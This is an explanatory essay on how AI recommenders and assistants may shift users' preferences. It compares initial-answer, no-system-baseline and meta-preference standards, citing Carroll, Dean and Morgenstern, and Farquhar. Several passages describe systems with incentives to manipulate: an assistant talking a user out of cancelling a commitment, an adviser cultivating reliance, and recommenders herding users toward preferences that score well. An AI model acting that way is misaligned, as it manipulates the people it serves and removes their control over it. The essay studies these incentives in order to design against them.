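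This test supports the original answers less than the story of Ulysses seems to. Under it, the statement that better expresses Alice's current values governs. Her old instruction can govern because it is better evidence of those values, but it has no authority of its own once she no longer holds the values it expressed. Ulysses's earlier order passes the test because he still wanted to get home while he was tied to the mast.

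Standing and Lawlor, in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, defend such contracts for people with severe episodic mental illness who have relapsed before. They argue, among other things, that competence comes in degrees, so a patient who refuses treatment may pass the usual test of competence and still be less competent than when she signed. Something similar may be true of Alice late at night, though surely to a smaller degree. It is hard to see how it could be true of the documentary-lover, who isn't ill, has no history of regretting comedies, and never asked the service to ignore her if she changed her mind. *Ulysses Contracts* (2002), a dissertation that defends these arrangements, acknowledges that modern Ulysses contracts differ from Ulysses's own and need further justification, and treating every questionnaire answer as such a contract would need much more.

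Alice's assistant may also be unable to bind her in practice. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "hard" commitment devices, which remove options, from "soft" ones, which change the incentives, for instance by a penalty. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI assistant, unlike most people, could credibly commit to carrying out a plan, provided the person can't switch it off. But Alice can presumably switch hers off, and she can also order from another app. The assistant may not even manage a soft commitment. *Empty Commitments* (2026) calls an agent's promise empty if, when the time comes, nothing the agent can do would carry it out. An assistant that keeps no memory between conversations makes an empty promise when it agrees to refuse her future requests.

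### Lock-in

Bob's protection depends on when the system records his preferences. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist at that point. Under those preferences, showing him conspiracy content always scores higher than doing nothing, so the system keeps showing it to him. If he later stops believing the theories and wants no more of the content, his new preference doesn't count toward the score, and the highest-scoring policy is to convert him back.

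This is lock-in, which means holding a person to preferences recorded earlier, even after they would have changed their mind. Carroll and colleagues borrow the term from debates about whether advanced AI could freeze the values of whole societies. In their more ordinary example, Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on what he endorsed then may encourage those patterns, even though he would have come to question them.

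So the argument about incentives must have a gap, and another of their examples shows it. In a version of the video game *Overcooked*, a person and a robot make soup together. A finished soup is worth 25 points, and the person also gets enjoyment worth $\theta$ for each onion he puts in a pot and $1-\theta$ for each plate he delivers. Doing a task makes him like it more, so each onion moves $\theta$ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

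A player who starts at $\theta = 0$, caring only about plates, sees an onion while crossing the kitchen that he could drop into a pot on his way back. Doing so would take almost no effort and would help the team's score. But it would also move $\theta$ to ½, after which he would choose to do more work with onions, which earns no reward under his original preferences. A robot that maximizes the initial-reward objective therefore has a reason to block his way to the onion. His actions are scored only by his original preferences, but his later preferences affect those actions, so the robot can still gain by controlling them.

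An obvious remedy is to ask again from time to time and retrain the system on the new answers. This works when the change happens whatever the system does, but not when the system prevents the change. If the documentary-lover has a baby and comes to prefer comedies, she will say so when the service asks. But suppose she would have come to prefer them by watching one now and then, and the service, following her first answer, never shows her one. She will then answer "documentaries" every time, and each answer will be sincere and up to date. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about converted Bob, who would ask to stay as he is.

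She can turn off any film she doesn't like, but that doesn't put a comedy on the list. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), which studies lock-in between people and language models, similarly argues that a user may have the final choice over whether to use what an assistant produces and still lack control over what it does.

### The reluctant poet

Serving people's original preferences can cause lock-in, but it can also lead people to change. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will find that he dislikes the life.

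The best policy by Derek's original preferences is to encourage him to become a poet and to keep encouraging him afterward. Once he becomes a poet, his preferences change, and he scores every step of his new life at −10. If this happens at the first of 100 steps, the other 99 total −990 by the preferences he has while living through them. The assistant keeps encouraging him because the initial-reward total doesn't include these later scores. It would do the same if he scored each step at −1,000. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the best policy by a person's initial preferences can be arbitrarily bad by the preferences they have later.

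A system that maximized the real-time objective would leave Derek alone, but it would go wrong with natural Bob, whom the initial-reward objective protects. Switching from one objective to the other is therefore not a general fix.

A defender of this view might say that Derek got what he asked for, since he never claimed that poetry would make him happy. That reply would be fair if he were miserable but still glad to be a poet. But Derek no longer wants that life at all, so the assistant is urging him to pursue an ambition he has lost.

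Carroll and colleagues' other example is less plausible, as they admit, but it shows more clearly how an assistant can satisfy an old preference by replacing it. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three, and then he drinks two, as he originally wanted. His score rises from −1 to 0 by his original preferences, but it is −5 by his new ones, because he is missing a higher target and worrying about it.

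Following the original answers also works badly in the clickbait example, because a recommender that keeps to the trusting user's first scores goes on serving clickbait after she has found out what it is worth. Her first scores were free of the recommender's influence because she hadn't used it yet, but that also meant she didn't know what she was choosing.

### Keeping preferences where they were

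A related aim is to leave the preferences themselves unchanged. Dean and Morgenstern pursue it in their model, in which a person's taste turns towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes. They measure success at each step by $p_t^\top p_0$, the alignment of her present taste with her initial one, so the total shortfall, or regret, over $T$ showings is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl(1 - p_t^\top p_0\bigr)$$

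Always showing her the item closest to her original taste does not keep the regret low. Suppose her affinity for that item is 0.9. Repetition draws her taste all the way to it, and from then on the shortfall is 0.1 at every showing. With a step size of 0.1, the regret is about 98 after 1,000 showings and keeps growing in proportion to their number.

Dean and Morgenstern's algorithm shows a random mixture instead. It draws item $q_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, and the average pull on her taste then depends on the matrix

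$$\Sigma = \sum_i \alpha_i\, q_i q_i^\top$$

Over many showings, her taste settles in the direction that this matrix stretches most, its dominant eigenvector. The algorithm chooses the probabilities so that this direction is $p_0$.

If the system shows two films equally often, each 30 degrees from her taste and on opposite sides of it, their sideways pulls cancel on average. The matrix scales her original direction by cos² 30° = 0.75 and the sideways direction by sin² 30° = 0.25, so her taste tends to return to where it began after a run of one film has moved it. If the films are 60 degrees away, the two factors swap and the same mixture moves her taste to one side. At 45 degrees the factors are equal and nothing pulls her taste back.

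A catalogue with only pure comedies and pure documentaries, at right angles to each other, therefore can't hold the taste of someone who likes both equally. To be rich enough, the set of items must allow $p_0$ to be built by adding up items with positive weights, after reversing those she dislikes, without putting too much weight on items far from $p_0$. A computer can check this efficiently for a given catalogue.

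If the catalogue passes, the regret is, with high probability, at most

$$4e^2(s+2)\left(1 + \log\frac{T+s}{s}\right) + T\,\lVert v - p_0 \rVert$$

where $v$ is the direction the mixture holds her to and $s$ is a constant that sets how impressionable she is at the start. When $v = p_0$ the last term vanishes and the bound grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so over a long run each tenfold increase in showings adds about the same amount. The result also requires that the items in the mixture don't point in conflicting directions, and that she becomes less impressionable over time. With a constant step size her taste never settles, though it may stay close.

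Dean and Morgenstern describe this aim as non-manipulation, which is fair within their model because a taste does not change there unless someone influences it. They leave changes that come from within the person to future work. If someone's taste would have changed anyway, a mixture designed to return it to $p_0$ also locks her in.

### Learning the original preferences in time

The algorithm needs to know $p_0$, and the service usually has to infer it from reactions to films, each of which moves the taste that it is supposed to reveal. Dean and Morgenstern show that this doesn't make the original taste unrecoverable. If the service knows which items it has shown and how strongly each one pulls, it can write every reaction as a function of $p_0$ alone:

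$$y_t = \frac{q_t^\top \Phi_t\, p_0}{\lVert \Phi_t\, p_0 \rVert}, \qquad \Phi_0 = I, \quad \Phi_{t+1} = (I + \eta_t\, q_t q_t^\top)\,\Phi_t$$

The matrix $\Phi_t$ accumulates all the pulls so far. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the items shown cover every dimension of taste, the relation between initial tastes and reactions is locally invertible, which means that no two nearby initial tastes produce the same reactions, though distant ones might. The proof assumes reactions without noise, and they leave open how to estimate the initial taste $p_0$ from noisy ones. A real service would also have to know each user's step size, which seems difficult.

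It is safer to ask before the first film. This view gives the answer its highest value, 40 in the film-service example, so the service should ask even if asking loses 39 in value. The answer's value then falls with delay. After 10 evenings of comedies it is worth 0.4 × 90 = 36. After 20 evenings, knowing who used to love documentaries would be worth 32, but by then everybody says "comedies", so the answer is worth nothing. The service could ask what people *used* to like, but Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* that people remember poorly how they once valued an experience.

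Mistakes in the first answer are also harder to correct. Suppose a documentary-lover presses the wrong button and the service records her as a comedy-lover. After 20 evenings she behaves like one, so the record looks accurate. If 10% of users answer wrongly, a check that caught every error would be worth up to 10, which equals the loss from asking the question. The corresponding term in Dean and Morgenstern's bound is $T\lVert v - p_0\rVert$, which grows with every showing if the service aims at the wrong taste. This term overstates the loss from a small error, but a constant error does cause some loss at each showing.

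There may also be no untouched answer to collect, because an answer given before this system influenced the user can still reflect another system's influence. A new user of one film service has probably used several others, and Bob may have become a conspiracy theorist somewhere else.

### Expiry dates and revocable commitments

The formula uses $\theta_0$ to score every step up to $H$, whether $H$ is ten evenings or ten years away. Few people would want their answers to a questionnaire to bind them for ten years, so a defender of this view needs to explain when an answer expires.

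A fixed expiry date for the answer would help with natural drift. In the earlier case of unexpected drift after 20 evenings, the average, judged by each evening's preferences, was 68. If the answer expires after 50 evenings and the service asks again, the average is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88, before subtracting the burden of the questions. But if the service sets the date, it gives her later preferences priority over her earlier ones, which contradicts the view. The date fits the view better if she sets it herself as part of the first answer. Alice could have told the assistant to refuse for three months and then ask her again.

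The shortest possible expiry is a single step. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that, at every step, reads the person's current preferences and plans the next $H$ steps by those alone. An argument by the philosopher Isaacs fits this version better than the original. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss Anne, who wants to go on travelling but expects that she would prefer a settled life if she had a child. Isaacs holds that she should choose by the utilities she has now, even if that stops her later self from getting what it wants. But by the same reasoning, next year she should choose by the utilities she has then. With Derek, the re-planning assistant encourages the poetry until he is averse to it and then stops. It still keeps converted Bob as he is.

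Another option is a commitment that the person can revoke. People already make these without machines. *Bound* (Emens, 2025) describes people who sign "contracts" with themselves, which have no legal force but help them make a change they want. Alice's assistant could refuse tonight but accept a cancellation that takes effect tomorrow. A passing craving would probably be gone by then, but a real change of mind would last, so the delay would do roughly what the test in *Binding the Self* requires.

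Many people may not commit themselves even this far. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a study in which participants wrote standing rules for what an AI agent could do. For most rules, they chose to have the agent ask them each time, and when it asked, they often approved actions that went beyond their original requests. The paper concludes that setting permissions involves designing commitments as well as eliciting preferences, and that an interface should make clear which decisions a rule settles and which it leaves for later.

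The assistant may also have an incentive to undermine a right to cancel. If it is always scored by Alice's original answer, her cancellation lowers the score, so an assistant trained on that score has a reason to talk her out of cancelling during the night, much as the robot had a reason to keep the cook away from the onion. To remove this incentive, the cancellation would have to change the score as well as the assistant's instructions, and the assistant would have to gain nothing by preventing it.

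## The view that preferences without the system's influence should govern

A viewer who loves documentaries may have a baby and want comedies by the twentieth evening, for reasons that have nothing to do with the film service. The service will keep showing her documentaries if her first answer governs. If her present wants govern instead, it will treat her new taste like one it produced itself by showing her comedies for twenty evenings. Many people will want to distinguish a change the service caused from one it didn't. Since people change anyway, the fair standard seems to be the taste she would have had if the service had left her alone.

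The no-system baseline is the course a user's preferences would have taken if the system had done nothing. Courts make a similar comparison when they award damages. They try to put an injured person where she would be now without the injury, which may not be where she was the day before it. A service that follows the baseline allows for changes that would have happened anyway, such as those that come from growing up, having children or getting bored, but it gets no credit for satisfying a taste it created. It also seems to have nothing to gain from changing anyone, since by definition its actions can't affect the preferences used to score it.

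### Judging by the baseline and holding people to it

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues turn this view into two different objectives. Both refer to $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, the imaginary policy under which the system does nothing. The *natural-shifts* objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

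The inner sum runs over every state of mind $\theta$ that the person might have been in at that step without the system, and weights each one's score by its probability. What she actually wants at that step has no effect on the total. The *constrained real-time* objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[U_{\mathrm{RT}}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

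Here $U_{\mathrm{RT}}$ is the real-time total defined earlier, so her actual preferences determine the score. But the system may use only policies that leave every possible course of her preferences as likely as it would be without the system's influence.

The first objective uses the baseline only to evaluate outcomes, so the system may still move the person's preferences away from it. The second objective forbids this. Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life, would go on longing if his assistant did nothing. The natural-shifts objective therefore scores the poet's life by that longing, and the assistant talks him into it, just as it did when his original preferences governed. The second objective's constraint prevents this, because becoming a poet would change what he wants.

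Bob fares better under both objectives. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first meets him. Optimizing for his original preferences would keep him one forever, but if the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state after one step. The natural-shifts objective therefore uses his conspiracy-theorist preferences to score the first step and his natural preferences to score the rest. The best policy shows him one last piece of conspiracy content, which scores 100 points instead of −100, and then stops. The constrained objective forbids even that last piece because it would delay his return to his natural state.

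In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, the constraint rules out every policy except doing nothing. It is also weaker than it looks, because it compares the probabilities of preferences rather than each person's preferences. A service could satisfy it by preventing one documentary-lover's natural change in taste and causing the same change in another, although neither would then have the preferences she would have had without the service.

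### What the question is worth by the baseline

Suppose that a quarter of the film service's documentary-lovers would have moved to comedies at evening 20 anyway. The other three quarters would have kept their taste, though the service can still wear it down. The service knows these proportions but can't tell who belongs to which group. The baseline tastes score all 100 evenings:

| Users, by baseline taste | Share of users | No question, comedies for all | Question, films follow the answer |
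|---|---|---|---|
| Comedies throughout | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| Documentaries throughout | 30% | 0 | 100 |
| Documentaries for 20 evenings, then comedies | 10% | 80 | 20 |
| Average | | 68 | 92 |

Without the question, the average is 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 80 = 68. With it, the average is 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. The answer is worth 92 − 68 = 24, which exceeds the asking cost of 10, so the service should ask.

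If first answers governed, the answer would still be worth 40. The difference of 16 comes entirely from the users who would have drifted. Acting on the answer leaves each of them 100 better off by their original taste but 60 worse off by the baseline, because they get documentaries for 80 evenings after they would have stopped wanting them. If the service could predict who would drift, it could switch those users to comedies when their tastes changed, and the answer would be worth 32.

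More generally, if a fraction $f$ of documentary-lovers would have drifted, the answer is worth 40 − 64$f$ for $f$ up to one half. (Beyond that, the service does best by showing documentaries for 20 evenings and then comedies, and the answer is worth 8.) Asking stops being worthwhile when $f$ passes about 47%. A service that has never asked can't learn $f$ from its own records, since all its documentary-lovers prefer comedies by evening 20.

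Forbidding departures changes the calculation again, because a service that hasn't asked may no longer show everyone only comedies. Suppose, as before, that there is no natural drift, and that one documentary every ten evenings is enough to keep a documentary-lover's taste alive. Without asking, the service can then reach at most 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58. With the answer it can still reach 100, so the answer is worth 42, slightly more than under any of the other views.

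### Estimating a course that nobody observed

All of this requires knowing the baseline. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate it from records a recommender already keeps, and to train new recommenders to keep users' preferences near it.

The records list which items each user saw and which one she chose. A neural network takes a user's history and estimates her next preferences as a vector $u_t$, which gives an item $x$ the value $x^\top u_t$. Nobody can check the estimate directly, because preferences don't appear in the records. The method therefore assumes that the odds of a person choosing an item rise exponentially with its value. The estimate and this assumption together give a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the choices people made.

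The network can then simulate a recommender that nobody has deployed. In each round, the new recommender offers some items, the network estimates the user's preferences, and the simulation draws a choice and adds it to her history. Many runs together forecast how users' preferences would change. The forecast is more reliable if the old records come from various recommenders, because the new one will create histories that are not in those records.

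Next, the designers list some "safe shifts", changes that they trust not to be particularly harmful. The 2022 paper uses two. One is no change at all, and the other is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, which stands in for natural drift. Ideally, the data would come from a user who could see and take in all the available content and had full control over how her preferences developed, but no such user exists.

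The last step penalizes departures from the safe shifts. The distance between the course under a new recommender and a safe course is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is what the user chooses under the new recommender. It is large when she values her choices much more than she would have if her preferences had followed the safe course. On the film service, each comedy that a converted documentary-lover enjoys, and that her baseline self would not have enjoyed, adds 1.

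Subtracting the penalties and collecting terms gives a training objective that is a weighted sum of three scores for the same items: one based on the user's current preferences, one on her initial preferences, and one on the preferences she would have had under the random recommender. The penalty is therefore closer to judging by the baseline than to forbidding departures from it, and enough extra engagement can still outweigh the penalty for a departure.

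Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 of them for training. Tastes were directions on a circle, and users in some regions chose more predictably, so a recommender could raise engagement by herding people there. The simulation was built to reward manipulation, and it can show whether a penalty prevents it but not how common it is. These were the totals when the recommenders trained on the true users and all three scores had equal weight:

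| Preferences that score the items | One-step horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum, as published | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalized recommender trained on that sum. The paper also describes the loss of engagement as slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which few companies would readily accept.

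A second test is more informative because the recommenders trained only on the learned model of users, as a real company's would have to. The true users then scored the results. The sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, so the training carried over to true users. The learned model was less reliable for measuring harm. It put the sum for the unpenalized recommender at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. When scoring by preferences under the random recommender, it gave the unpenalized recommender's items 1.48, when the true score was −1.83. A company that relied on the model would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated how far the worse one led people from the baseline.

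### Taking away the motive

A penalty gives the system a reason not to change people, but doesn't remove its existing reason to change them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove that existing reason. They start from a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. A system has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. In a recommender, one path runs from the recommendation through the user's preferences to her later clicks.

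Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by steering it deliberately. People's preferences are their main example. A path-specific objective cuts the path through the delicate part. In simplified notation, the system picks the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

where $U$ is total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state as it would have been under a default action $\bar a$. The system gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves by changing $Z$.

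They illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and an ordinary learner pushes him into the river. If the designers treat his position as a delicate state and calculate rewards as though he stays where he is, the robot gains nothing by pushing him, so it takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path. It adapts to changes in the delicate state but has no incentive to cause them. Similarly, a film service should recommend more comedies to a new mother whose taste shifts toward them, without causing that shift.

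Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to specify $Z_{\bar a}$. Designers can simulate a default policy that they trust, write a rule for how preferences usually evolve, or freeze preferences at a recorded value. If the recorded value is the user's first answer, the third option is essentially the view that the original answers should govern. Those answers then serve as a crude estimate of what the user would have preferred without the system, for people whose preferences would not have changed much.

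In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, all three versions slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so accurate recommendations changed their tastes although the recommender had no incentive to do so. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the remaining side effects are harmless, a condition they call stability. Their example is a user who, given her present views, would be most interested in content that would radicalize her.

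The film service fails this condition. Asking the question helps documentary-lovers, but removing the service's incentive to convert them does not, because it never had one. With a quarter of documentary-lovers drifting anyway, the answer is worth 24 under a path-specific objective, so the service asks. If asking carried a penalty of 30, the service would skip the question and continue converting people as a side effect.

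Another difficulty is that no experiment can identify these effects beyond a single step without extra assumptions. The experiment would need a user who has seen a recommendation and gained trust in the service, but whose tastes have evolved as if she had never seen it. Designers can simulate such a user, but the results then depend on the assumptions in their model of her.

### Budgets, caps and short horizons

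Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend the theory by replacing the penalty with a budget. They assume that people may themselves want a limit on how far a system changes their preferences. At each step, they measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy. The total over time must stay below $B$, and no single step may exceed a smaller limit. They present a formal sketch with no experiment, and leave open how to choose $B$ or the baseline.

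Comparing *expected* preferences can miss large changes. If a recommender is equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes, the average of her possible preferences may not change, and the recommender then uses none of its budget. A measure that compared the whole spread of outcomes, as the 2024 constraint does, would detect the change.

An influence budget that leaves any room for growth also leaves the system with an incentive to increase its influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI adviser that gets more approval for the same answer from a user who relies on it. The adviser therefore works to make her reliant, up to a point that depends on how much it values the future. With a patience of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, it stops at one third of full influence, and with 0.9 it stops at eight ninths.

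*MONA* (2025) uses the same kind of diagram as Farquhar and colleagues to analyse a system that optimizes one step at a time and relies on an overseer's approval for foresight. It proves that such a system has an incentive to control its present state and reward but not later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control them all. Although the paper is about systems that cheat on long tasks rather than changing tastes, the result suggests a way to remove long-range incentives without estimating a baseline. This method wouldn't stop clickbait, which is rewarded within one step.

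### People who have never been without the system

A sixteen-year-old who has watched recommended videos since she could hold a tablet has no earlier tastes from which to estimate what she would like without the recommender's influence. *Social Physics* (2026) describes recommenders, navigation apps and marketplaces as very large-scale interventions that often have no untreated control group. Experiments that keep some people off a service can supply part of the comparison, but they can't show how this girl's tastes would have developed if she had grown up without recommendations.

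It is also unclear what "without the system" means. The user might otherwise have used a rival service, read whatever her friends passed around, or spent the time outdoors. The random recommender in the 2022 paper matches none of these alternatives, and it changes tastes too. In the paper's simulation, it shifted them in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. This baseline depends on what someone chose to stock, since a random draw from a catalogue that is nine tenths comedies will be mostly comedies.

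The current feed, which a company might prefer as the baseline, isn't neutral either. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) models a platform that initially underestimates a user's interest in some category. Revising its policy is costly, so the platform does so only if the expected gain exceeds a threshold, and a modest mistake can persist. A temporary intervention that shows her more of the category raises her consumption. If this new evidence pushes the expected gain above the threshold, the platform revises its policy, and her consumption stays higher after the intervention ends. Measured against the old feed, the increase would count as an induced change, even though the old feed was showing her too little of what she already liked.

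Defenders can answer that each company needs to subtract only its own influence. The baseline for a film service is then the user's life without that service, but with her friends, her job and all the other services she uses. This baseline is at least well defined, and it fits the idea that companies should be responsible for what they cause. But it fails when several services influence her in the same way. If five services show her only comedies, and any four would be enough to make her love comedies, each company can truthfully say that she would have come to love them without its service.

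The 2022 paper contains a more technical reply. A second network uses a user's later choices to estimate what she wanted when she joined, and a third simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. This could help a service that did not ask users about their preferences at the start. But the estimate goes back only to the user's first day on the platform, and real records never include what would have happened under a different recommender, so they cannot be used to check the simulation. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes more generally that simulations of recommenders can explore what would have happened otherwise but depend on assumptions that may not hold outside them.

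People might also reveal their baseline by using a service less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who cut their consumption to limit how far their opinions drift from innate ones. In an example from related work, *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user with an innate opinion of −1 keeps receiving content at +1. Her opinion moves furthest if she keeps clicking as before. If she clicks less and less, it returns to −1, though in the long run she gets no benefit from the platform. If people's opinions do return this way, a service could learn the baseline from users who take a break. But the models assume that people have innate opinions, which the objection questions. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, tastes stay where the last recommendation left them, so a service could learn nothing about the baseline from a break.

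Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that the do-nothing policy is hard to define in practice, but they still find it useful for analysis. They conclude that designers should be more cautious about influence where this policy is especially hard to define. That seems sensible, although it doesn't give a service a number to put in the formula.

### Bad drift and welcome influence

Even if we knew exactly what people would prefer without the system's influence, those preferences might be a poor guide. Left alone, some people drift into gambling, or into the unhealthy patterns of thought that brought Charlie to his therapy chatbot. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline works for limiting manipulation but is insufficient where people's existing course reflects addiction, discrimination or violence. Advertisers, employers and relatives also deliberately influence how preferences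 change "naturally".

A defender can hold this view without claiming that the baseline is good. The 2022 paper calls its shifts safe only in the sense that designers have some reason to trust them, and it notes that the list will leave out many harmless changes. The defender can argue instead that a film company has no right to improve its customers' tastes, whatever those tastes are. I find it hard to see how the same argument could cover a therapy chatbot, whose users came to it in order to change.

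The most serious objection to the constrained objective is that it rules out teaching and therapy whenever they change what someone wants. Diana, who is tired, would stay on the couch even though her AI trainer could get her exercising. Kanwal and Tran's budget can accommodate an AI tutor by taking a human tutor as the baseline, so that the AI may change a student about as much as a good teacher would. This is a reasonable rule for schools, but it works because somebody has already decided that a teacher's influence is welcome, and the baseline can't justify that decision.

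Farquhar and colleagues' approach allows the system more influence, since designers choose which parts of a person to treat as delicate, meaning that the system should have no incentive to change them. A tutoring system could have an incentive to improve a student's algebra without having one to make her love algebra. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice. In therapy it may be impossible to treat a patient's wants as delicate, because they are often what she came to work on.

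Another reply is to use the baseline as a minimum. Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Someone whose present and future selves both prefer piano lessons to no lessons could then take them, however much the lessons changed her. The system still couldn't nudge Diana, because her tired self objects.

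The natural-shifts objective is more permissive than either version of the constraint. If a woman would have kept wanting to learn the piano without any system, the objective scores piano lessons by that desire, so an assistant may teach her even though the lessons will change her tastes. But Derek would also have kept wanting to be a poet, so the objective scores the two cases alike. They differ in how each person feels about the change afterward, which the objective leaves out.

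## The view that people should judge the change itself

The woman who always wanted to learn the piano will probably be glad that lessons changed her tastes, while Derek regrets becoming a poet. This suggests another standard, by which a change is acceptable if the person accepts it. A system that may change people should then find out which changes they accept.

This standard doesn't treat influence as suspect in itself, so it can allow teaching and therapy. It may also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even though the numbers in both are the same. Diana, tired on the couch, can refuse to get up and still wish she were someone who wanted to exercise, but natural Bob presumably has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist.

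Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their notation expresses such wishes only indirectly, because $R_\theta$ scores what the system does and not the move from one state of mind to another. They suggest letting reward functions score those moves too. A simple way to do this would be to give each step the value

$$R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + M_{\theta}(\theta_t, \theta_{t+1})$$

where $M_\theta$ is the worth of the change in the eyes of someone in state $\theta$. But the $\theta$ under $M$ has no date. Whoever builds the system must still decide whether the person judges the change before it happens or afterwards, and most of the trouble with this view comes from that choice.

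### Wanting to want something

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its best-known form. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. An addict who wants the drug but wants to be free of the craving has both. Frankfurt thinks that when the addict gives in, he is a bystander to the forces that move him.

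In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they learn mainly from behaviour. Suppose someone stops scrolling and a video plays for twelve seconds. She may enjoy such videos, find them eye-catching but a waste of time, or hate this one, or her husband may have started talking to her. The recommender records the same thing in each case, so Brown concludes that a better recommender could hardly avoid asking users.

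People do seem to have wishes that don't show in their behaviour. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let participants set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Although they weren't paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. A recommender that learned only from these people's earlier scrolling could not have discovered that they wanted to scroll less.

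### Why the cause of a change is not enough

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, use this point to criticize methods that compare a person with a no-system baseline. Even a method that identified exactly which changes a recommender had caused would not show which ones its users welcomed. If the recommender avoided all of these changes, it would fail users who wanted to change, and might leave them stuck with tastes they wanted to lose.

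Ashton and Franklin distinguish wanting a taste to change in the future from disapproving of it now. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on the cooking, and a service that preserved his dislike would not be helping him. Someone else can enjoy a film and wish she didn't, yet have no plans to change. A service that asked users only whether they approve of a taste, without asking permission to change it, could therefore easily do something they never requested.

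People also care how a change happens. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these attitudes preference-change preferences. A person might be happy to end up loving jazz but object to getting there through subliminal messages. Franklin and colleagues want psychologists, economists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers to study preference change together in a new "Preference Science". They also argue that what people do changes what they like, in reply to designers who often defend nudges as changing only what people do.

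Franklin and colleagues also argue that philosophers can't avoid meta-preferences by appealing to what someone would want if she were calm and fully informed. Some people think their emotional states reveal what they really want, so a theorist who favors the calm version has already chosen one meta-preference over another. But a weak meta-preference, they add, shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one. A viewer who loves comedies and vaguely feels that she ought to watch more documentaries hasn't asked anyone to change her tastes. They don't say how to weigh the two kinds of preference against each other, which a working system would need to do.

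As a practical measure, Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender ask for a user's consent before showing her an item it predicts will change her preferences. It could also show her what it has inferred about her, for instance that she likes 1970s musicals, and let her reject the inference.

### Legitimate value change

Ammann, whom Carroll and colleagues cite on which influence is legitimate, judges a preference change mainly by how it comes about. For example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and goes to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. Both end up loving jazz, so that taste can't be what is wrong in Elsa's case.

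Ammann proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person determines it herself and the more able she remains to slow, stop or redirect it. A recommender can produce a case that is unclear by this test. Finley had no particular interest in jazz until a recommender showed Finley video after video about its joys, and is now obsessed. Finley never set out to like jazz, and compulsive viewing may have made the change harder to stop, but the recommender did nothing comparable to what the cult did.

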